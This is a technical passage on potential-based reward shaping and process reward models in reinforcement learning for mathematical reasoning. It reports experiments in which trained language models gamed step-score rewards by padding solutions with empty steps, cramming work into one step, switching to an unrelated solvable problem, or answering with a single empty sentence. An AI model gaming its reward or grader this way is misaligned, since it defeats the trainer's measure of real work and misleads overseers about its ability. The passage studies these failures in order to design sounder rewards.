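With $\gamma = 1$, the added reward is the potential of the new prefix minus that of the old one. This stops the bicycle from circling because the added rewards sum to zero whenever it returns to an earlier state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, describes the potential as a landscape over the states in which no cycle brings a net gain. A written solution contains no cycles, because each new line makes the prefix longer. If the model writes "5 × 12 = 60" a second time, the longer prefix is a new state and can have a higher potential.

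In fact, any step reward on written solutions is a potential difference. Let $f_t$ be the step reward at step $t$, and take the running total as the potential:

$$\Phi(s_t) = f_0 + f_1 + \dots + f_{t-1}, \qquad \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) = f_t$$

The reward of 0.3 per correct line, which favoured eight copies of the same multiplication, is also a difference in potential, with the potential rising from 0 to 0.3 to 0.6 and so on. The difference form alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. That guarantee comes from setting the potential to zero at the end, which makes the last step subtract whatever the earlier steps added.

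Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that a nonzero potential at an end state can change the best policy. In his example, an agent chooses between two end states, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Starting from a potential of 0, it receives $1000\gamma$ for the first and $100 + 10\gamma$ for the second, so it prefers the end state with no reward whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. The need for a zero potential is easy to overlook in a task with a single end state, because a nonzero potential there adds the same amount to every finished attempt, at least without discounting. But a language model has a separate end state for every answer it could write. Grześ requires the potential to be zero wherever an attempt stops, so the condition also covers solutions that the trainer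 cuts off at a token limit.

In this setting, an added reward is exact shaping if and only if the step rewards have the same total for every complete solution to the same prompt. If the reward is exact shaping, the step rewards telescope to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the prompt. Conversely, if every solution has the same total $C$, the running total minus $C$ is a potential that produces these rewards and ends at zero. The implicit rewards in PRIME do not meet this condition. They are differences, but they add up to the model's score for the whole solution, which varies from answer to answer.

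A trainer can add any step rewards and leave the best policy unchanged by subtracting their total at the end. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) convert another kind of bonus, which rewards an agent for things like exploring, into a potential-based form. In two small grid worlds, the conversion kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could also speed up training.

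The end condition is still sometimes missing from recent work. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, use a language model's rating of an agent's progress as the potential. They prove that the ratings cannot change the set of best policies, however wrong they are, assuming an endless task with $\gamma$ below 1, where the leftover term $\gamma^N \Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to nothing. Their numerical check, however, uses a task that the best policy finishes in two moves. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a potential of 1 everywhere, the best return is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81 = 0.71, where 0.81 is the leftover term. The best policy stayed the same in all four of their tests, but the task has only one end state. With $\gamma = 1$ and many possible answers, the leftover term does not shrink and can change which answer earns the most.

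### A short correct solution and a long wrong one

Suppose a PRM gives every step a score of 0.9. One solution reaches the right answer in 3 steps, and another reaches a wrong answer in 10 steps because it is padded. The table shows the reward each solution receives when the potential of the prompt is zero.

| Added reward | Correct solution, 3 steps | Wrong solution, 10 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
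| None | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of the scores | 3 × 0.9 + 1 = 3.7 | 10 × 0.9 = 9.0 |
| Sum of the scores, last step left out | 2 × 0.9 + 1 = 2.8 | 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 |
| Exact shaping, running total as potential | 0.9 + 0.9 − 1.8 + 1 = 1 | 9 × 0.9 − 8.1 = 0 |
| Exact shaping, latest score as potential | 0.9 + 0 − 0.9 + 1 = 1 | 0.9 + 8 × 0 − 0.9 = 0 |

Summing the scores puts the padded solution ahead by 5.3 points. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern in other tasks that end, where bonuses that recur at every step can favour longer attempts or delay the ending. They add that a bonus given only once avoids the accumulation but can still change which attempt is best.

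Leaving out the last step's reward does not help, because the other nine padded steps are still rewarded. Grześ proposed this remedy in earlier work but later rejected it, because the same problem can arise in the states just before the end. Exact shaping restores the original returns of 1 and 0, whichever potential the trainer uses. The Delta rule rewards the difference between successive scores, and progress rewards are based on changes in the estimated chance of success. Both have the difference form, so whether they are exact also depends on the last step.

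Subtracting the potential at the end can make the reward for a correct final step negative. With the running total as potential, the last step of the correct solution receives 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. The full return is still right, but a learner that gives too much weight to immediate rewards could learn to avoid finishing. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) guards against this by keeping the potential at or below 0.9, less than the goal reward of 1, so the step that reaches the goal always receives a positive reward.

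### Exact shaping is only a baseline

Exactness has a price, which shows in the weight that each step receives in the policy gradient. If $G_t$ is the original return-to-go at step $t$, the shaped one is

$$G'_t = G_t - \Phi(s_t)$$

The subtracted number depends only on the prefix, so it is a baseline and can change only the variance of the gradient. The step's own score drops out because it belongs to the next prefix, whose potential cancels.

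In the pencil problem, the prefix ending in "5 × 12 = 60" might have a potential of 0.7. If the model next writes "60 + 6 = 66" and fails, that step gets a weight of 0 − 0.7 = −0.7. If it correctly writes "60 − 6 = 54" and then makes a mistake in the division, the subtraction also gets −0.7. The PRM may have scored the two steps very differently, but exact shaping gives either one the same weight in a single failed solution.

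A good baseline still reduces noise in the gradient. The model succeeds from that prefix in seven attempts out of ten. The average squared weight of the next step, a rough measure of this noise, is 0.7 with no potential and 0.21 with a potential of 0.7. With a potential of 8.1, the running total after nine padded steps, it would be about 55. An exact but badly chosen potential can therefore add enough noise to obscure the training signal without changing the signal's average.

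In GRPO, exact shaping leaves the advantages unchanged when the trainer compares whole-answer returns. All the answers in a group start from the same prompt, so shaping shifts every return by the same $-\Phi(s_0)$. The group mean shifts by the same amount and the standard deviation stays the same, so the shift cancels when GRPO computes the advantages. *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the underlying point for language models. Its potential is a prediction of how much text remains, fixed at zero when the model ends its answer, so all answers to one prompt receive the same offset.

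Because of this cancellation, exact shaping lacks one of the main attractions of process rewards, a learning signal when every answer in a group fails. The returns stay equal, so the model still learns nothing from the group. A step reward that gives some failed answers a higher total return than others has changed the objective, by the test of equal totals. That change may be useful, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

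In *DeepSeekMath*'s version of GRPO for step rewards, the added reward does not fully cancel, because the method normalises individual steps rather than whole answers. Take two wrong answers, one of 3 steps and one of 10, to a prompt with a potential of 0.5. Exact shaping gives each a total of −0.5, so the mean over all 13 steps is about −0.077. Subtracting this mean adds 0.077 to every step. Before division by the standard deviation, the short answer's total becomes −0.27 and the long one's +0.27. The first step of the longer wrong answer therefore has a positive advantage, even though the step rewards were exact before the trainer normalised them.

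### Using the score of the step itself

To let a step's own score affect its weight, the trainer has to give less weight to what comes later. Generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, does this. As Zhang, Yang and colleagues set it out, the method first computes a residual for each step from a value estimate $V$, then adds up the residuals with decreasing weights:

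$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{i \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^i\, \delta_{t+i}$$

The residual is the shaped reward with $V$ as the potential, and $\lambda$ is an extra discount between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$, the sum of the residuals telescopes to the return-to-go minus $V(s_t)$, which is the same as using $V$ as a baseline. At $\lambda = 0$, only the step's own residual remains.

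If $V$ is the true value of each prefix, the residuals are the true advantages, and later ones average zero, so discounting them does not change the expected gradient. If $V$ is wrong, discounting most reduces the final term, which takes back the credit given earlier. Suppose the trainer uses the running total of the 0.9 scores as its value estimate, with $\lambda$ at 0.95, a common setting. The first step of the correct solution gets a weight of 1.03, and the first step of the padded wrong solution gets 1.55. With $\lambda = 1$, the weights would be 1 and 0. A trainer who wants to credit individual steps without changing the expected gradient can therefore rely on this method only if the potential is the true value, which the trainer does not know.

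If PPO's value network learns the shaped rewards perfectly, it predicts the original value minus the potential, and the potential cancels from every residual. *Reward Shaping* states more generally that shaping leaves the advantages unchanged. Shaping can help PPO only while the value network is still inaccurate, but tests by Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that this may be most of the time for reasoning models.

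Wiewiora proved a closely related result for Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated returns for every action in every state. If two learners have the same experiences, but one receives shaping rewards and the other instead starts with the potential added to its table, their estimates change by identical amounts throughout training. They also choose each action with the same probability, provided their choices depend only on differences between the estimates, as in nearly all common methods. For such learners, the potential acts as an initial guess about the value of each state, which experience then corrects.

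### Potentials that change during training

A trainer may want to update the PRM as the policy improves, as PRIME does, which makes the potential a moving target. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the best policy still stays the same if the potential of each state is the one in force when the agent arrived there:

$$F(s, t, s', t') = \gamma\,\Phi(s', t') - \Phi(s, t)$$

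Here $t$ and $t'$ are the times of arrival at $s$ and $s'$. On leaving a state, the agent loses the same amount it gained on arriving, so the sum still telescopes. The potential does not have to converge, and Devlin and Kudenko ran experiments with random potentials that never did. Wiewiora's equivalence fails in this case because a table of initial values cannot include later changes to the potential.

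The reward for reaching a prefix and the deduction for leaving it don't cancel if the trainer rescores the prefix in between and its score changes. If an old PRM adds 0.6 and a new one subtracts 0.9, the solution loses 0.3 for a reason unrelated to the task. Language-model trainers can easily avoid this by scoring each finished solution with a single version of the PRM. In GRPO, all the answers in a group need the same version, or their starting potentials will differ.

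Recent papers disagree about whether this result holds when the potential changes during training. Müller and Kudenko rely on it while improving their potential throughout training, recomputing the stored rewards after each update. Zhang, Yang and colleagues advise training the potential first and then freezing it, because the standard guarantee assumes a fixed potential. The algebra supports Müller and Kudenko as long as the same version of the potential scores an attempt from start to finish. Freezing is still the more cautious choice, because a changing potential also changes the noise in the gradient and the values that the value network has to learn.

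The potential also must not depend on the action the agent is about to take. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found this flaw in a method that turned arbitrary advice into a changing potential over state-action pairs. Its inventors had claimed that starting the potential at zero would leave the best policy unchanged. But the amount subtracted at any moment is the current potential, not the initial one, and it differs between actions, so it can change their ranking. For written solutions, the trainer may therefore subtract a score for the old prefix but not one that already takes the next step into account.

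### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers which policy is best, but not how fast an agent learns it. Hounwanou and colleagues separate these two questions and prove a result only about the first. A potential can leave the best policy unchanged and still slow learning down. Wiewiora notes that in deterministic tasks with a goal to find, Q-learning can need exponential time if its initial estimates are too low, but only polynomial time if they are high enough. Klassen suggests choosing a potential close to the optimal value. In a grid world where moves succeed 80% of the time, one can use the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, but nobody has such a simple formula for a hard mathematics problem.

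In experiments, an added reward that preserves the best policy does not always speed up learning, and one without that guarantee can help or hurt. Behboudian and colleagues corrected the flawed method so that it preserved the best policy, and found that good advice then no longer sped up learning. Wang, Tang and colleagues had language models write reward functions for agents in grid worlds, without requiring the functions to come from a potential. On a task that involves finding a key and opening a door, success rose from 2.3% with no added reward to 97.6% after several rounds of revision. On a task that involves crossing a gap in lava, reward functions written in one attempt lowered success from 64.4% to 38.2%. These agents were small networks in toy environments, so the results are weak evidence of how large either effect would be in language models.

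In practice, trainers use limited samples, clip their updates and stop before the policy is optimal, so two rewards with the same best policy can still produce different models. The guarantee means that a padded wrong answer cannot earn more in total than a right one, but training may still fail to find the right one.

The theorem also does not cover what goal a trained network learns, because it compares policies only by the reward they earn on the training task. One network might work towards a correct result and another towards high step scores. If they write the same solutions to every training prompt with the same probabilities, they count as one policy on that task, although they might behave differently on a new one.

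## How models exploit step scores

Few experiments with step-score rewards use exact shaping. Most combine the scores by a simpler rule, then add the result to the outcome reward or use it as the only reward. This aggregation rule determines which solutions earn the most. The table applies four rules to the pencil problem, with invented scores for a PRM that judges correctness. The PRM gives 0.9 to a correct calculation, 0.2 to a mistake, 0.3 to a line that builds on the mistake and 0.98 to a harmless remark.

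| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Average | Minimum | Last score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.47 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Wrong, with the question restated ten times first | ten times 0.98, then 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 | 11.2 | 0.86 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| One empty sentence | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Useless text outscores the sound solution under every rule. The padded wrong solution scores highest under the sum, and the empty sentence scores highest under the other three. Adding an outcome reward of 1 would raise the sound solution's score to 1.9 under the average, the minimum and the last score, which is enough to make it the highest. Under the sum, its score would reach only 3.7, far below the padded solution's 11.2.

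### Summed scores

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used summed step scores as part of the reward when training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, with PPO. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and each step earned its PRM score, which was at most 1. Six extra steps scoring 0.9 each would therefore add 5.4 points, more than a correct answer.

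When hard labels are based on 8 sampled completions per step, a line that only restates the question nearly always gets a label of 1. A PRM trained on these labels therefore learns to give high scores to lines that don't advance the solution.

The next table shows accuracy on the MATH test set when the model always picks its most probable next token. The outcome-supervised reward model in the third row scores only the finished solution.

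| Reward in training | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None (the model before training) | 24.90% |
| Outcome reward | 30.58% |
| Outcome reward and the score of an outcome-supervised reward model | 30.57% |
| Outcome reward and summed PRM scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16% |
| Outcome reward and normalised PRM scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66% |
| Outcome reward and normalised PRM scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36% |

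Training on summed step scores cut the model's accuracy by more than half in one pass through the data. The number of steps per solution and the total length both rose sharply, but neither changed much when the trainer added the outcome-supervised model's score instead. A KL penalty applied throughout training did not prevent the collapse.

One sample answers a question about the tenth term of a number sequence. Its first steps, such as "Understand pattern." and "Establish formula.", name parts of a plan without carrying them out, yet the PRM scored them between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps are only an emoji or a single word, such as "ready" or "nothing". The solution has a return of 146.42. Since each step can earn at most 1 and the answer at most 5, the solution must contain more than 140 steps.

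The PRM did give the last steps low scores, from 0.12 to 0.20, but even a score of 0.12 adds more to the return than stopping does. When all scores are positive, every extra step raises the return, so a PRM that detected every empty step could still reward the model for writing more of them.

Gao and colleagues confirmed this without any training. They took a correct solution to a problem about sharing 220 baseball cards and padded it by adding nonsense steps such as "Step done." at the end, repeating a middle step, or repeating the final line that states the answer. When the step scores were summed, nonsense steps and repeated middle steps both raised the return far above that of the original solution.

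### Length penalties and normalisation

Subtracting a fixed penalty for every step does not reliably prevent padding. An extra step then raises the total only if its score exceeds the penalty. In the pencil example, a harmless remark scores 0.98 and a real calculation 0.9, so any penalty high enough to deter the remark also makes each real calculation lower the total. With a lower penalty, adding the remark still raises the total. In the tests with padded solutions, all three kinds of padding still scored higher than the original under a length penalty.

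Length normalisation divides the sum of the scores by the number of steps to give an average. This caps the return, but adding a line with an above-average score still raises the average. If the sound pencil solution ended with ten more statements of the answer, each scored 0.98, its average would rise from 0.9 to 0.96. Gao and colleagues found the same effect when they repeated the final line often enough. They tested length penalties and length normalisation only on these constructed solutions, so the results show which texts earn higher rewards, not how quickly a model would find them.

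Gao and colleagues trained a model with scores normalised as in *DeepSeekMath*. Accuracy held for two epochs and then fell sharply. A likely reason is that subtracting the mean penalises steps with below-average scores, such as one-word nonsense, but still rewards harmless remarks with above-average scores, so the model can keep padding its solutions with them. Gao and colleagues then designed two transformations, Clip and Delta, that cap the total step reward.

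### Averages

Rahman and colleagues trained models on averaged scores and observed two opposite exploits. They used GRPO, with 16 solutions per problem, to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they had first taught to mark off its steps. Their 14-billion-parameter PRM wrote an explanation and a verdict for each step, then a verdict on the whole solution. The training reward did not use the known answers.

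In the first of these experiments, the reward for a solution with $n$ steps, of which the PRM approved $k$, was

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

where $y$ is 1 if the PRM accepted the whole solution and 0 otherwise. The number of steps rose steadily during training. On one problem, the model needed 19 steps early in training and 39 later. Both solutions reach the correct answer of 70, but the later one opens with a remark that it must understand the problem, and it spreads simple conversions over several lines.

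Longer solutions can earn more even though the fraction $k/n$ never exceeds 1, because a rejected step lowers the fraction less when there are more accepted steps. If the PRM rejects one step, the fraction is 0.9 for a 10-step solution and 0.95 for a 20-step solution. With a weight of 0.4, the difference in reward is only 0.02, but GRPO rescales it. If every solution in a group has one rejected step and the same verdict $y$, and half have 10 steps and half have 20, the short ones get an advantage of −1 and the long ones +1. This difference is as large as the one between right and wrong answers in an evenly split group under an outcome reward. The low weight therefore does little to limit the advantage of longer solutions when the verdicts in a group agree.

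The second experiment used a rule from RL Tango, an earlier method. In a solution with $K$ steps, each approved step earns $1/K$ and each rejected step earns $-1/K$, so the total is again an average of the step verdicts. This time the model put its entire solution into a single marked step.

The cause is how the trainer normalises rewards. As in *DeepSeekMath*'s version of GRPO for step rewards, it normalises the step rewards of all solutions in a group together, then computes each token's advantage by summing the normalised rewards from its own step to the end of the solution. For example, a group might contain two flawless solutions, one with ten steps that earn 0.1 each and one with a single step that earns 1, so both total 1. The mean over the eleven steps is about 0.18 and the standard deviation about 0.26. After normalisation, the single step's reward is +3.16 and each of the ten steps'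 rewards is −0.316. The first step of the longer solution therefore gets an advantage of −3.16, although the PRM approved every line.

The method weights this step component at 0.2 and the verdict on the whole solution at 0.8, but the weighted gap between the two solutions is still about 1.26. The PRM made the exploit easier because it tried to split the single block into parts and typically approved the first part, which was enough for a positive reward. Rahman and colleagues trace the exploit to dividing by the number of steps, which makes the reward largest when there is only one step.

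Another rule, Selective Advantage, filters the advantages. The trainer computes one advantage from the verdict on the whole solution, then sets it to zero for steps the PRM approved in bad solutions and steps it rejected in good ones. This rule doesn't reward the number of steps, yet without a step penalty, solutions grew longer throughout training. The PRM found few errors in very long solutions and approved nearly all their steps, so in bad solutions the filter removed the penalty from almost every step. Selective Advantage still had the best average on three benchmarks, 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for training on the whole-solution verdict alone. This suggests that the step verdicts contained useful information.

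### Rewarding each sentence separately

Padding can also arise when the trainer neither sums nor averages the scores. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained small reasoning models to answer questions from a supplied passage. A detector checked each sentence of the reasoning against the passage and gave it 1 if the passage supported it and −1 if not. These rewards applied only when the final answer was correct; otherwise, every token in the reasoning got −1.

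Each token received the reward of its own sentence, minus the average reward of all tokens in the group. If that average is 0.4, a supported sentence gets +0.6 and an unsupported one gets −1.4. Copying a fact from the passage is the safest way to write a supported sentence, while a conclusion drawn from two facts risks being marked unsupported. Training therefore makes restatement more likely, even though adding sentences doesn't increase a total reward.

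In one training sample, the model is asked which of two films, *Wild City* or *Codine*, has the director who was born earlier. It repeatedly writes that Ringo Lam directed *Wild City* and Henri Colpi directed *Codine*, and that this agrees with the passage. It also copies out the directors' birth years, 1955 and 1921, but ends its reasoning without comparing them. Nearly every sentence is true, so a better detector of unsupported claims would not have helped.

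To discourage this, Nie and colleagues used a second model to measure how similar two sentences are. If a supported sentence closely resembles an earlier one, its reward drops by 0.2 for each time the model being trained has returned to that earlier sentence, so the first repetition earns 0.8 and the fifth earns nothing. Training triggered this penalty at rates from 9.84% to 15.51%, depending on the model, and the rate was highest for the model that produced the film example.

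Removing the penalty modestly lowered that model's average accuracy on five question sets, from 62.3% to 61.1%, and the share of answers that the passage supported, from 79.8% to 77.9%. Removing a separate penalty on word-for-word repetition lowered accuracy much more, to 54.7%. Paraphrased padding wasted text but seldom led to a wrong answer, as literal loops did. The experiment also shows that withholding step rewards from wrong answers does not remove the incentive to pad correct ones.

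### One verdict for the whole solution

Instead of rewarding individual steps, a trainer can use only the PRM's final verdict as the reward, so the number of steps has no direct effect on it. But when Rahman and colleagues first tried this, the training reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, and accuracy on competition problems fell to nearly zero.

The model had learned to append a problem it could solve. In one sample, it was asked how many minutes a 9-kilometre walk takes, including a coffee stop. It answered 2.5 instead of 204, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −½ more than once, and the PRM accepted the solution. Judging the steps did not protect the verdict from exploitation here. The policy exploited the step-by-step PRMs sooner than a reward model that gave only a verdict, where the same collapse came at about training step 400.

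Rahman and colleagues stopped the exploit with format rules. A solution received no reward unless it had exactly one marked answer, exactly one boxed result and no text after the answer. Under these rules, training with verdicts from the PRM that explained its judgements gave an average accuracy of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for a PRM that judged steps without explanations and 43.9% for a reward based on the true answers. Random rewards brought no improvement, so not just any reward would have helped this model.

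The 3.5-point lead is somewhat uncertain because two of the six benchmarks are sets of only 30 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and the difference on each is a single problem. The result still shows that a PRM's output can be a usable reward, at least for the length of this run, once a program blocks the easiest exploit.

In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed a similar collapse over a longer run. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with scores from a 20-billion-parameter language model as the only reward. This judge read the problem, a reference solution and Qwen's solution, and gave 1 for fully correct reasoning, 0.5 for reasoning with minor faults and 0 for reasoning with a fatal flaw.

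The reward raised accuracy on a set of olympiad problems to 44.0% over the first 300 training steps. Solutions then grew much longer, and accuracy stopped improving. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the training reward climbed to 1.0. Solutions eventually reached about 6,500 tokens.

Tan and colleagues attribute the collapse to a feedback loop. Eventually, the judge gives some credit to a long, wrong solution. If the other solutions in its group score lower, GRPO gives it a positive advantage, and the model writes more solutions of the kind the judge misgrades.

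Tan and colleagues' collapsed model also learned to switch to an unrelated problem. They gave it a number theory problem and sampled three solutions. Each began with 1,500 to 2,000 tokens of relevant work, then switched to the same exercise about perpendicular vectors and gave that exercise's answer, 2. A model trained on outcome rewards solved the number theory problem all three times, with solutions about half as long. The collapsed model still solved an easier problem in all three attempts. It seems to switch mainly when it is stuck. Both groups used policies from the Qwen2.5 family, so other models might learn a different exploit.

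The judge was acceptable by ordinary standards. On 500 solutions that the model wrote before this training, it matched the majority score of three human annotators 91.2% of the time. Such a test cannot measure how the judge will grade texts that become common during training only because the judge overrates them.

Rewarding longer solutions can cause accuracy to collapse even without a judge. Tan and colleagues replaced the rubric score with the solution's length, compared across all solutions in a group, and kept a separate outcome reward. Accuracy ended at 1.7%. Multiplying the rubric score by the correctness of the answer prevented the collapse.

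### The last score and the minimum

The last step score and the minimum look safer than a sum because neither can grow without limit. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on the 2024 AIME problems. The only reward was the last score for a PRM that predicts success, or the minimum score for one that detects errors.

When the reward was the last score from a Skywork PRM that estimates the chance of success, it rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. The model had learned to write elaborate, fluent but incorrect solutions.

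Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of the gain came from style by having the trained model's solutions to new problems rephrased without changing the mathematical content. Training had raised the average reward on these problems from 0.246 to 0.641. Rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, which removed 43% of the gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the remaining 57% to content. This remainder may not reflect better reasoning, because a PRM can also overrate a wrong argument for its structure or choice of method, and the model's accuracy during training indicates that any real progress was small.

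The second run used the minimum step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The model answered every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

Scoring a solution by its lowest step score favours this answer, because adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it. If each real step has a 5% risk of rejection, ten steps have a 40% risk that at least one is rejected, while a sentence that makes no mathematical claim has almost no risk. The PRM made no error in the usual sense, since the sentence contains no mistake. The same PRM did well on ProcessBench, which does not test whether a PRM notices that a solution is missing.

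These runs used a small model, few problems and no reward for correct answers. Such a model rarely solves AIME problems legitimately, which makes exploiting the step scores comparatively rewarding. But the models that Gao and colleagues and Tan and colleagues trained also collapsed, even though they could solve a good share of their problems.

### Why a different rule does not repair the scorer

When the scorer is the only source of reward, a right solution and a wrong one with the same list of step scores get the same reward under any aggregation rule, because every rule computes the reward from those scores alone. The choice of rule does affect which of the scorer's errors yields the most reward. To exploit the sum, a model only needs worthless steps to score slightly above zero. To exploit the minimum, it needs the scorer to accept an empty solution, and to exploit the last score, it needs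 the scorer to be wrong only once, at the end.

Whether a model finds such an error depends on the scorer, the model and the length of training. Reinforcement learning is well suited to finding these errors because one overrated solution in a group is enough to make similar ones more likely. Rewarding agreement with the majority vote among the model's own answers has the same weakness. When Rahman and colleagues did this, accuracy at first kept pace with training on correct answers, then collapsed after 150 steps as the model learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

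A fix has to use information that the step scores lack. The format rules add a little, because a program checks the text itself and catches an appended problem whatever its score. An outcome reward adds much more, because it directly separates right answers from wrong ones, but the step reward can still outweigh it. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the total reward for more than a hundred padded steps outweighed the 5 points for a correct answer.

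Bounding the step reward ensures that a right answer earns more than a wrong one, but a model that seldom finds the right answer may still earn more by not attempting the problem. In the pencil example, suppose the trainer adds the average score to an outcome reward of 1. A right solution then earns 1.9, a wrong one 0.47 and the empty sentence 0.98. A model that succeeds in 4% of its attempts averages about 0.53 per attempt, less than it would earn with the empty sentence. Attempting the problem earns more only if the model succeeds more than about 36% of the time.

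The table lists what each rule favours and what models did when researchers trained them on it.

| Rule | What the arithmetic favours | What trained models did | Experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | Any extra step with a positive score | Wrote strings of one-word steps | Gao and colleagues |
| Average, normalised per solution | Safe steps that dilute rejected ones | Split easy operations, from 19 steps to 39 | Rahman and colleagues |
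| Average, normalised per step | Few steps with a large reward each | Put the whole solution in one step | Rahman and colleagues |
| Separate reward for each sentence | Sentences with little risk of rejection | Restated facts from the passage | Nie and colleagues |
| Verdict on the whole solution | Any text that wins the judge's approval | Switched to an unrelated problem they could solve | Rahman and colleagues; Tan and colleagues |
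| Last score | A high estimate at the end | Wrote fluent, wrong solutions | Tiwari and colleagues |
| Minimum | Few claims that could be wrong | Wrote one empty sentence | Tiwari and colleagues |

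## Rewarding the difference between successive scores

Gao and colleagues designed Clip and Delta to stop the padding in their experiments. Clip penalises only low scores. Delta rewards the difference between successive scores, so it resembles potential-based shaping, but it lacks the guarantee of exact shaping and still favours steps with high scores.

### Clip and Delta

Let $x_k$ be the PRM's score for step $k$ of a solution with $K$ steps. Clip compares each score with a threshold $\eta$ that the trainer chooses:

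$$r_k = \min(x_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

A step that scores below the threshold receives a penalty equal to the shortfall, and every other step receives zero. With a suitable threshold, most steps receive zero and training concentrates on the bad ones.

Delta subtracts the score of the following step:

$$r_k = \begin{cases} x_k - x_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ x_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

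Delta omits the last step's score because the outcome reward already guides that step. Gao and colleagues also combine the two methods by clipping the scores before applying Delta. The table shows all three versions for a five-step solution with invented scores and a threshold of 0.8.

| Step | Score | Clip | Delta | Clip, then Delta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
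| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.9 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |

Suppose the model writes the third step three more times and each copy also scores 0.8. The plain sum of the scores rises from 3.9 to 6.3, while the other three totals stay the same. Under Clip, each copy gets 0. Under Delta, the original third step and the first two copies get 0, and the last copy gets the 0.1 that the third step got before. If the model copied the fourth step instead, each copy would lower the total by 0.1 under Clip and leave it unchanged under Delta.

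Delta's total stays the same because the intermediate scores cancel, leaving only the first step's score, 0.9. The combined version's total is the first clipped score, which is never above zero. When Gao and colleagues applied the methods to artificially padded solutions, both capped the return, and Clip lowered it further as the repetitions increased.

Clip puts an upper limit on a solution's total process reward but no lower limit. At a threshold of 0.8, ten correct but difficult steps that each score 0.2 would lose 6 points in total, more than the 5 points that a right answer earned in these experiments. The solution would earn −1, less than a one-line wrong solution that the PRM scores above the threshold.

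### Small gains over the outcome reward

Gao and colleagues tested the methods on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, the model whose accuracy had fallen to 11.16% with summed scores. The table gives its accuracy on the MATH test set after five epochs, with greedy decoding (always picking the most probable next token) and with sampling from its probabilities.

| Reward in training | Greedy | Sampled |
| --- | --- | --- |
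| Outcome reward only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Outcome reward and Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Outcome reward and Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Outcome reward and both | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Both methods prevented the collapse, but their advantage over the outcome reward alone is much less certain. The best greedy accuracy is 0.86 points higher, a difference of 43 of the 5,000 test problems. Clip has the lowest greedy accuracy and the highest sampled accuracy, so the results don't show which version is best.

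The next table compares the combined version with the outcome reward alone on all six models that Gao and colleagues trained. The differences are in percentage points on MATH.

| Model | Greedy, outcome only | Greedy, with Clip and Delta | Greedy difference | Sampled difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 30.58% | 31.44% | +0.86 | +1.15 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 70.26% | 70.94% | +0.68 | +1.84 |
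| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 76.34% | 76.78% | +0.44 | +0.41 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 60.14% | 60.54% | +0.40 | +1.78 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | 76.42% | 76.00% | −0.42 | +0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.16% | 83.38% | +0.22 | +1.27 |

The average gain was about 0.4 points for greedy answers and 1.2 points for sampled ones. Sampled accuracy rose for all six models, which is the best evidence that the step scores helped. On GSM8K, the gain in sampled accuracy ranged from zero to 0.83 points. The chance of finding at least one right answer in 16 attempts at a MATH problem barely changed, rising by about 0.1 points on average.

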